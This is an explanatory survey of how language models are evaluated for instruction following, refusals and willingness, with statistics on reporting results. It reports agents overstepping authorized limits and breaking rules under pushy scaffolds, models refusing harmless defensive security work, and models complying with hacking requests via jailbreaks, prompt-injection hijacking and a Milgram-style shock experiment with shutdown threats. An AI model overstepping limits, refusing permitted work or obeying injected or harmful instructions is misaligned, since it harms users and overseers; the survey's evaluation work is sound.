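In Xu and colleagues' tests, models met 91% of the requirements about meaning and manner but only 38% of the format constraints. IFBench's constraints are deliberately awkward, which lowers the scores for format. An instruction about manner can also be very hard to follow if it goes against a habit from training. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that helped people reflect on their experiences in a randomised trial. The agent kept to a two-sentence limit in 72% of its replies in one of the studies. Its instructions also told it not to be overly agreeable, yet it praised or validated the participant in about a third of its turns.

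### How adherence falls over a conversation

SEQUOR tests whether ten open-weight models and one closed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, keep to constraints for 50 turns. Its 1,400 conversations use constraints taken from real users' requests, and a turn counts as a success only if the reply meets every constraint in force at that point.

| Constraints | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
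|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% |
| Three, from the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% |

With a single constraint, accuracy fell by about half a percent per turn on average. The growing number of constraints explains part of the 63% fall. But once the user had added all three, accuracy was lower than when the user had stated all three at the start, so adding them gradually also made the task harder. In the random condition, the open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B stayed above 70% throughout and lost 13%, compared with 9% for Gemini. Most of the other open-weight models ended below 60%.

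Truncation may explain some of the decline with fixed constraints. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, the software dropped the oldest messages, which could include the constraint. Truncation can't explain the decline in the random condition, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

Length alone doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), models scored 0.778 when they received the whole request in one message and 0.734 when the same request opened a long conversation that never changed it. The score fell to 0.469 when the user's wishes changed over the same number of turns.

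A 2024 study cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found drift much sooner, with models departing significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no decline between four and ten turns, and models met the earliest constraints as often as the latest. However, the earlier replies in their conversations were fixed text from another strong model, whereas in SEQUOR a model sees its own earlier replies, including those that broke the constraint. If models tend to repeat their own mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals, this difference could explain part of the disagreement.

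Models can often restate a constraint they are breaking, so forgetting isn't the whole explanation. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) asked seven models to repeat their instructions at intervals while they developed research proposals. The rate at which models broke a constraint they could restate was above 50% for four of the seven with one grader and for six with another. Asking for the restatement lowered this rate for some models but not others.

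### Agents and their rules

An agent may receive rules in its system prompt, in a project's instruction file and in the descriptions of its tools. *Harness-IF* (2026) places rules in different locations and compares the results. Some rules concern how the agent works, such as running the tests before saving each change, and it may be impossible to tell from the finished program whether the agent followed them. *OctoBench* (2026) therefore records the entire run and checks it against a list of rules.

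A grader that checks only results would miss many violations. In *MultiVerse* (2026), 30.6% of failed attempts at instruction-following tasks ended in the correct state with a correct final response but broke an instruction. Violation rates varied widely among open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest rate of all the models in each of nine categories. GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate, 10.0%, for rules about procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls.

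*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) used real projects instead of a benchmark, comparing 2,053 instructions from project files with the changes three widely used coding agents had made. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed many instructions every time and never followed others. Some of the compliance may be coincidence, since a project's rules often match what an agent would do anyway.

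Agents also overstep limits consistently. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stayed within limits on data, tools, scope and time, running each task four times. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, the three models with the highest violation rates did so in about 83–86% of runs. Rerunning the agent would therefore rarely help. Checks outside the model are more promising. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system that turns written rules into automatic checks and reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

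An agent can also break a rule because it never read the rule. The same paper cites an experiment with rules for AI contributions to software projects, in which agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder. Evaluators need the record of the run to tell whether an agent never read a rule or read it and ignored it.

### Whose instructions count

Instructions can come from the developer of a product, from its user, and from text the model reads while working. Researchers call the order of priority among these sources an instruction hierarchy. The developer's system prompt usually comes first and the user's requests second. The model should treat emails, web pages and documents as information, and should not follow commands in them unless the developer or user has given it reason to.

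In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the developer's instructions conflict with the user's request. The system prompt tells a social media assistant that its knowledge of trends ends in early 2023 and that it should admit this when asked about later events. The user then asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as the latest available. It could have helped the user without breaking the developer's rule by offering general advice and admitting the limit.

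*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes a conflict between a user's instruction and a document. OpenAI told an agent to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's documentation asked for a submission to a public website. OpenAI's explicit instruction should take precedence here. But an agent can't ignore every instruction in a file, because people write project files for agents to follow. It has to work out who wrote the text and what authority that person has.

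Attackers exploit this difficulty by hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. CAISI calls these attacks agent hijacking and measures how often they succeed. In its test, the agent works in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, some of which contain an attack. CAISI checks whether the agent carried out any part of the attacker's task.

The first part of the test used 31 publicly available attacks, with four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI chose the attack that worked best on each model in separate trials. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In the second part, an automated system kept searching for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but fewer than the American closed models.

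The result against public attacks is good evidence that GLM-5.2 doesn't obey every instruction it reads. It is weaker evidence of safety against a determined attacker, who could develop new attacks. The adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs of the search, so the ranking might differ for other tasks or hiding places. The closed models had their system-level safeguards switched on, so some of their advantage may come from those filters rather than the models themselves. The comparison is still fair for a customer choosing between a closed service and an unprotected copy of GLM-5.2.

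A low hijacking rate is useful only if the agent still does its job. An agent that ignored all instructions in emails would be very hard to hijack, but it would also fail when its user asked it to handle the requests in their inbox.

### Hard cases

Most benchmarks leave out contradictory instructions. Canaverde and colleagues, for example, removed sets of constraints that their graders considered incompatible, such as writing entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles contradictions. If the instructions come from different levels of the hierarchy, the model should follow the higher-level one. If a user changes their mind, the later instruction should normally replace the earlier one. If contradictory instructions appear in the same message, the model should ask which to follow or state which it followed, and a grader should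 accept either response.

Models sometimes fail to follow instructions because the instructions are unclear. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini, acting as a simulated investor, struggled to keep to its goal when the system prompt was unclear about which assets it could use, but kept to it consistently when the prompt was explicit. An evaluator who tested only the unclear prompt would have blamed the model for a problem with the prompt.

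An instruction can also conflict with the truth. Meta used MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict its own knowledge. In cases where the grader could establish that knowledge, gpt-oss-120b stayed honest 87.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 48.4% for Qwen3-Coder. A test that rewarded only obedience would reverse this ranking. But MASK counts evasive replies as honest, so gpt-oss-120b's score may include some refusals.

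A model can satisfy the constraints in an instruction without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues gave a model a maths problem about a flower shop, with constraints on length, keywords and highlighted text. After training that rewarded only meeting the constraints, the model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and never solved the problem. A program that checks only the constraints can reward this reply. The researchers reduced this behaviour by also rewarding replies that a second model judged to be good answers, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6% to about 30%.

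Outdated instructions cause a similar problem. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study in which two coding agents were given an instruction file that no longer matched the project's code, and followed the file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to say that the code took priority raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, so the agents could evidently use the current code but needed to be told to. Counting their original behaviour as a failure seems harsh, since they did what the file said.

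An agent that reaches its goal by breaking a stated limit has shown capability but failed at instruction following, even if the user likes the result. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* gave agents tasks that they could not complete without breaking a rule, so the correct response was to stop. A scaffold that pushed agents to keep working raised the violation rate of every model, though it improved their results on a capability benchmark. The rate returned to its original level when a simulated user questioned the agent, but stayed high when the user was quiet. Evaluators who use such a scaffold to measure endurance should check for broken rules as well as finished tasks.

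## Willingness: when models refuse and when they go along

A model should refuse some requests, so greater willingness isn't always better. A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal.

Evaluators need one set of prompts to measure how many harmful requests a model carries out and another to measure how many harmless ones it refuses. Neither figure means much alone, because a model could score perfectly on the harmful prompts by refusing everything, or on the harmless ones by refusing nothing.

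Harmless prompts test for over-refusal only if they look harmful. A question about how to kill a frozen program, for example, contains a violent word but is an ordinary request for computer help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two collections of such prompts. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 in ten categories. XSTest's creators found that models often refused because they overreacted to particular words.

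*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that, among open-weight models, newer Llama and Qwen models refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors, while Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models. The older tests are now too easy for the best models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six closed models on several over-refusal collections and found the classic ones close to saturated.

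### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search each reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This misses refusals with unusual wording, and each list of phrases works in only one language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* adds French and German lists because OR-Bench's original list covers only English.

Language models can also do the grading. OR-Bench's grader sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both types of refusal in its over-refusal rate. Jordan uses four labels: complied, partial, refused and clarify. A reply counts as compliance only if two graders from outside the tested model's family both label it "complied". Jordan checked 100 replies by hand and agreed with the graders' shared verdict 91% of the time.

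A model's measured over-refusal rate can change a lot depending on which responses the evaluator labels as refusals. Suppose a model fully answers 60 of 100 harmless requests, gives only vague advice on 25 and openly refuses 15. Its over-refusal rate is 15% if the evaluator counts only open refusals, and 40% if vague advice counts too.

A model can comply with a request without giving useful help, because its advice may be vague, leave out a crucial step or get the facts wrong. An evaluator who counts every reply without a refusal as help will overestimate how useful the model is, both to criminals and to everyone else.

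Refusals are also partly random. Jordan repeated prompts that a model had refused, and between 9 and 144 prompts per model got a mixture of refusals and other replies. A single run can therefore be misleading about how a model usually responds to a particular request.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to help with hacking in two ways. It wrote 30 single-message requests for help with activities such as planning attacks, developing malicious code, carrying out sabotage and evading security software. Since many hacking tasks have legitimate uses, CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

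Language models graded the replies, and CAISI reports the share they judged fully compliant. A separate score measures relevant detail as the percentage of keywords from the request's rubric that appear in the reply. This shows when a model agrees to help but writes nothing specific.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed. The low compliance rate is fairly convincing because this jailbreak was the most effective of the 30.

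GLM-5.2 never refused in the other test, which used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark of attacks on Chrome. CAISI counted the messages a model completed before it refused to continue or a filter blocked it, up to a maximum of 300. An agent can do a lot of work before it refuses, which a single grade for the whole run would hide.

An average message count of 150 could mean that every run stopped halfway, or that half the runs stopped immediately and the rest never did. Ten tasks is also a small sample. Even with no refusals, the true refusal rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 31%. However, AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its own hacking tests of recent open-weight models, and NIST found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work.

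GLM-5.2 is probably better at refusing openly malicious requests than some earlier Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of such requests in 2025 when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Just Security reports that one of DeepSeek's models never refused CAISI's requests for help with hacking or online fraud.

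### Wording and context

CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request lacks openly malicious wording. That would make the safeguards easy to avoid, since an attacker can leave out the purpose of the request.

This is plausible, but CAISI's two tests differ in format as well as wording. The 30 requests each called for a single written reply, while the ExploitBench tasks gave the model tools and hundreds of turns. GLM-5.2 may refuse less when it works as an agent, whatever the stated purpose. CAISI could check this by adding a criminal purpose to the ExploitBench tasks and removing it from the 30 requests.

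*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) provides cleaner evidence for the effect of wording. Three leading models refused one version of a hacking request and carried out another that differed only in its introduction. The paper recommends judging requests by their content. Its criteria include how much a reply would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need that kind of help.

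Changing the form of a request can have a similar effect. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a serious crime, but many would try to persuade someone else to commit one. Among newer closed models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted such persuasion, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers raised its reasoning setting. Closed models therefore vary widely too, and an evaluator has to report the settings along with the refusal rate.

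### SaferAI's comparison with Claude Opus 4.7

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking and on biology that has both beneficial and dangerous uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark.

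This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. The results probably differ because SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, had no stated criminal purpose.

The biology results are more consistent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded these replies for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer could score highly. Some of the difference may come from the filters on the closed models, which CAISI left on for this test.

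SaferAI's result is good evidence that an ordinary user would get more help with an attack from GLM-5.2 than from Opus 4.7. It does not show that Opus 4.7 refuses the right things, because a model could refuse a whole hacking benchmark either because it recognises dangerous tasks or because it refuses most things that resemble hacking. Telling these apart requires testing the model on harmless requests about the same subject.

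### When defenders get refused

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,390 such requests from student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. Models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These rates may not apply to newer models or stricter definitions of refusal, because the tests used models from 2024 and counted replies that offered only generic guidance as refusals.

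Refusals were concentrated in important work. Models refused 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Telling a model that the work was authorised seemed to make it more likely to refuse. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a statement and 11.6% of prompts without one. Defenders might have mentioned their authority mainly when a request sounded dangerous, which would explain some of the difference. The researchers therefore removed the statement from refused prompts, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a refused prompt sometimes succeeds when a user repeats it unchanged. Rerunning the prompts with their original wording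 would have shown how much.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found a similar effect in small models that people run on their own machines. These models refused more often when a prompt invoked legal authority. Campbell and colleagues suggest this may be because attackers often falsely claim authority, and models have learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack.

In July 2026, after AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, the company wanted language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The log contained real attack commands, and the closed models that Hugging Face tried first had safeguards that blocked the requests, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis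 in hours, though it says such work would usually take days.

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng describes a similar problem with a security review of his team's own software. Claude Fable 5 refused, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused after mapping out possible ways to attack the program. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed the review. Grading each response only as "complied" or "refused" would have missed the useful work GPT-5.6 Sol did before refusing.

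People disagree about what follows from these cases. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". According to The Next Web, he also says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Hugging Face says in its report that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

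Delangue and Ng both promote open-weight models, and their cases are anecdotes that don't establish how often models refuse to help defenders. But the cases show that refusals can hinder defenders, an effect that tests of harmful requests don't measure.

### Refusals by the host

A refusal may come from a host's filter instead of the model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found that the same model had very different refusal rates on two services.

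| Service | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Together, no added filter | 4% | 86.5% |
| Moonshot, with its filter | 70% | 98% |

Moonshot's service returned an empty reply to most of the harmless prompts, which Agarwal attributes to the filter. Reasoning was on at Moonshot and off at Together, so the table does not fully isolate the filter's effect. One person did the audit, and some of its figures are inconsistent. But the gap on harmless requests is so large that a test of Moonshot's service would be a poor guide to how a private copy behaves.

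Jordan records blocks by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. This is good practice, especially for open-weight models, because a user can avoid one provider's filter by switching to another provider.

### Politically sensitive topics

A model can also answer a question readily and mislead the user. NIST reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. A refusal rate would not reveal this problem. Counting these narratives would, but it would miss refusals, because a model that refused to discuss Chinese politics would repeat none of them.

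The ratio also does not show how common such answers were. Rates of 4% and 1% would give the same ratio as rates of 40% and 10%, but a user would notice the problem much more often with the second pair. An evaluator could describe political behaviour more fully by reporting the shares of accurate answers, misleading answers and refusals.

### An obedience experiment

Most refusal tests consist of one request, but a user can keep insisting. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 open-weight models under this kind of pressure by adapting Stanley Milgram's 1963 study. In the original, an experimenter ordered people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65% of participants continued to the maximum.

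In the new version, the model plays a teacher's assistant, and simple programs play the experimenter and the learner. The learner tries to repeat pairs of words, and after each mistake the experimenter tells the model to press the next of 12 shock buttons. The model must start its reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" and may then add a comment. If it refuses, the experimenter insists, up to five times over the whole run. The run ends if the model still refuses after that.

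The researchers varied three things:

- whether the model could see its own earlier comments
- whether the experimenter's last demand included a threat to shut the model down
- whether the program inserted "PRESSED" on every second turn without consulting the model

This gave eight conditions. Each model did 30 runs in each, for a total of 2,640 runs.

Of the 11 models, only Kimi K2.5 never pressed the last button, but few of the others pressed it regularly. Models reached it in 800 runs, or 30% of the total. The condition closest to Milgram's had no threat, no inserted replies and all comments visible. In that condition, models reached the last button in 65 of 330 runs, or 20%, and three fairly small models accounted for 63 of those 65.

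The table shows how often six of the models pressed the last button, out of 30 runs, in that condition and in the same condition with their earlier comments removed.

| Model | Comments visible | Comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 28 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3's result changed the most. With the comments removed, its history showed each button press but not any doubts it had expressed. Scaffolds often shorten an agent's history to save tokens, and this result suggests that doing so can make some models more compliant as well as leave them with less information about earlier steps.

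The reply format also affected the results. When a reply did not start with the required word, the program discarded it and asked again. A model could therefore refuse in the wrong format, receive the same demand again and comply. Between 33% and 62% of gpt-oss-120b's replies had an invalid format, depending on the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most invalid replies were refusals, but they have not confirmed this. Ordinary agent software can also discard refusals this way, so evaluators should read the replies it discards.

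The researchers suspect that small steps lead models to comply with demands they would otherwise refuse. The experiment can't establish this, because no run began with the last button or hid the model's earlier actions. The researchers also didn't test for statistical significance. Since Milgram's study is well known, some models may have recognised it and treated the shocks as fiction.

### How refusals distort capability scores

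When a model refuses a task in a capability test, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, refuses 30, solves 49 and fails the other 21. Its score is 49% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures, or 70% if the evaluator excludes them.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 49 / 100 | 49% |
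| Leave them out | 49 / 70 | 70% |
| Allow for any result | 49 / 100 to (49 + 30) / 100 | 49% to 79% |

The 49% figure is useful to a customer, who will get the same refusals. But it probably understates the model's capability, because each refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task.

Leaving the refusals out assumes that the model would have done equally well on them. If it could solve a share q of the refused tasks, its full score would be

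49% + 30% × q

If q is 70%, the full score is also 70%. But a model may refuse most often on the tasks that most resemble real attacks, and these may also be the hardest. If q is only 40%, the full score is 61%.

The range from 49% to 79% needs no assumption about the refused tasks. Its width equals the refusal rate, so it is informative when a model refuses 2% of tasks but nearly useless when it refuses 60%.

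In Agarwal's audit, a filter blocked Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 757 of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions. The model scored 26.4% with blocked questions counted as wrong and 65.1% on the questions that got through. If it had answered every blocked question correctly, it would have scored 85.9%. Kimi K3 scored about 89% without a filter, so its lead over an unfiltered Claude could be anywhere from 3 to 63 points.

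One remedy is to rerun the tasks that a model refused. AISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused short hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. A few repeat attempts got around the refusals. Suppose the model in the example above attempts 25 of its 30 refused tasks on a second run and solves 13. It has then solved 62 tasks in total and still refused 5, so the range narrows to between 62% and 67%.

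Rerunning refusals is less likely to inflate a score than rerunning failures, because a model that refuses at the start has not yet attempted the task. But if a model refuses after 200 messages, restarting the task gives it a second attempt. An evaluator can reduce this problem by continuing the run from the point of refusal.

### Should closed models have their safeguards on?

Rerunning a test does not help if the model refuses every time or a filter blocks every request. Evaluators can instead ask the developer for a version without system-level safeguards. CAISI used such versions of the closed models in its capability tests alongside GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI did the same in their joint test of Kimi K3. This requires the developer's cooperation, which an outside group may not get.

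Whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. Turning the filters off is fairer for measuring how far open-weight models trail in skill, because each task that a filter blocked would otherwise count as a failure by the closed model and make the lag look shorter than it is.

In the joint test, the strongest American models got much further than Kimi K3 through the simulated network attack. This comparison is a misleading measure of what the public can do because, as NIST notes, the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. A criminal who can't get past those safeguards might get further with Kimi K3, even though it is less capable at hacking.

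A company choosing a model for security work also needs test results with the safeguards on, because its staff will use the model that way. GLM-5.2 was more useful for Hugging Face's log analysis than stronger models that refused to read the log.

CAISI measured refusals in separate tests, with the closed models' safeguards set as they are for the public. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6, because a privately run copy would have none. Readers can therefore infer little from these tests about a hosted service with its own filter, and CAISI warns that testing such services could give different results, especially for safeguards.

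The capability comparison may still be slightly unfair to closed models. CAISI tested every model with its trained refusal behaviour in place. If closed models refuse more of the tasks, they lose more points, and the true gap in skill would be larger than the measured one. CAISI could show how much this matters by reporting the number of refusals beside each capability score.

### Are refusal tests of open-weight models pointless?

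People who have an open-weight model's parameters can remove its refusals. Some would therefore argue that evaluators should assume the model will attempt anything and measure only its capability. On this view, the people who worry evaluators most also have the strongest motive to remove the refusals, so evaluators can't learn from a high refusal rate what these people could do.

This is right about determined attackers. Someone estimating what a well-funded criminal group could do with GLM-5.2 should use its capability scores and ignore its refusals of most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests.

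However, most people use a model more or less as its developer released it. Its default behaviour affects whether someone who asks for dangerous help on impulse gets it, and whether a hospital's security team gets an answer. A company that builds a product on the model needs to know which requests the model will refuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, so the company evidently saw some value in them.

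Refusal tests also give only a lower bound on misuse. CAISI's tests measure how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts alone. Someone who can also change the model can get at least as much help, and possibly much more, so low compliance is only weak evidence of safety. High compliance is strong evidence of a problem, which makes GLM-5.2's ten ExploitBench runs without a refusal the more important of CAISI's two hacking results. They show that a user can get help with building attacks without changing the model.

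## How results are checked and reported

Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten runs, while the two most successful closed models completed it in six and seven. A reader needs to know how likely such a difference is to arise by chance before concluding that the closed models are better at this kind of attack.

### Luck between runs

Evaluators use confidence intervals to show how much luck could have affected a score. If they repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The simplest formula for a success rate is

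p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. For Kimi K3 it gives 10% plus or minus 19 percentage points, so the interval extends below zero, which is impossible. The formula works out the standard error from the observed rate, and one success in ten runs is too rough an estimate for that.

The Wilson interval works better with few runs. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. Solving for those rates gives

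(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For one success in ten runs this is (0.292 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or 1.8% to 40.4%. A more cautious "exact" method gives 0.3% to 44.5%.

| Model | Successes in 10 runs | 95% Wilson interval | p-value against Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2–40% | |
| Closed model | 6 | 31–83% | 0.06 |
| Closed model | 7 | 40–89% | 0.02 |

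A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. The table's p-values come from Fisher's exact test. Kimi K3 and the closed model with six successes had seven successes in 20 runs between them. There are 77,520 ways to choose which seven runs succeed, all equally likely if the models were equally good. In 2,220 of these, Kimi K3 has at most one success, and in another 2,220 the closed model has at most one. The p-value is therefore 4,440 / 77,520, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

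The comparison with the model that had seven successes gives a p-value of 0.02, even though the two Wilson intervals overlap slightly. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, so testing the difference directly is better. The large gap in the average number of steps also makes luck a less likely explanation, because that average includes progress in the failed runs. The p-value would have been about 0.002 with 20 runs per model and the same success rates of 10% and 60%.

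### Luck in the choice of tasks

More runs would show more precisely how well Kimi K3 attacks this network, but not how well it attacks other networks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

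Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. A model always solves 70% of them, never solves 20%, and solves each of the other 10% half the time, so it averages 75%. Let W be the average variance between attempts at the same question, and B the variance in the chance of success between questions. Here W is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and B is 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.75² = 0.1625. With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard errors are

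benchmark accuracy: √(W / nk)

generalised accuracy: √(B/n + W/nk)

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of error in percentage points.

| Attempts per question | Margin for these 200 questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.2 | ±6.0 |
| 5 | ±1.0 | ±5.7 |
| 50 | ±0.3 | ±5.6 |

Repeating the test 50 times makes the score on these questions very precise, but it hardly improves the estimate of how the model would score on similar questions. Improving that estimate requires more questions, and using four times as many would halve its margin of error.

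Two tests can have the same average score but very different kinds of variation. NIST gives the example of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, on each of which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On the word problems about small tables, the models mostly got a given question right every time or wrong every time. On the questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent from one attempt to the next. NIST separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question using a generalised linear mixed model, which is related to item response theory and estimates each question's difficulty. This gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the questions.

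Published error figures do not always cover the same kind of variation. CAISI reports a standard error of 2.9 points for GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which matches the chance variation expected from 285 pass-or-fail tasks. On ExploitBench, which has only 41 tasks, it reports 0.9 points. If that figure accounted for the choice of tasks, GLM-5.2's scores on individual tasks would typically be within six points of each other. This is very unlikely, because each task has 16 stages worth about six points each. The 0.9 figure probably covers only variation between runs, but a reader could easily mistake it for how precisely the benchmark measures GLM-5.2's skill at attacking browsers.

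### Repeating the measurement

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 and 24% two weeks later in UK AISI / CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither document explains the difference. In the earlier report, CAISI writes that it rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and switched on an option called AutoNudge. The joint assessment doesn't give these details for its own runs, so readers can't tell whether the settings changed.

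Chance alone could explain the 2.6-point gap between the two scores, but it would rarely produce one that large. If both scores have a standard error of 0.9 points, their difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The evaluators could have explained the gap in one sentence, but did not.

Simple question-and-answer tests are easier to reproduce. Epoch AI compared scores on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with its own results for one model from each of eight developers.

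| Model | Type | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | closed | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | open-weight | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open-weight | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | open-weight | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
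| Mistral Large 2 | open-weight | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Seven developers' published scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. The eighth developer, Mistral, had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. None of the differences between these scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and the developers of open-weight models did not overstate their scores more than other developers did.

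Epoch AI's test was lenient, however. Its standard errors of two to three points are roughly what the choice of 198 questions would produce. The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so their scores should differ only because of variation between runs, which is smaller. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 points might therefore reflect a real difference in set-up. Agreement on GPQA-Diamond is also weak evidence that scores on agent tests would agree, because the choice of scaffold alone can change those scores by 15 points. A model trained on the questions would also get an inflated score from both testers.

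*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these groups the scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of the differences may be noise, but probably not most of them.

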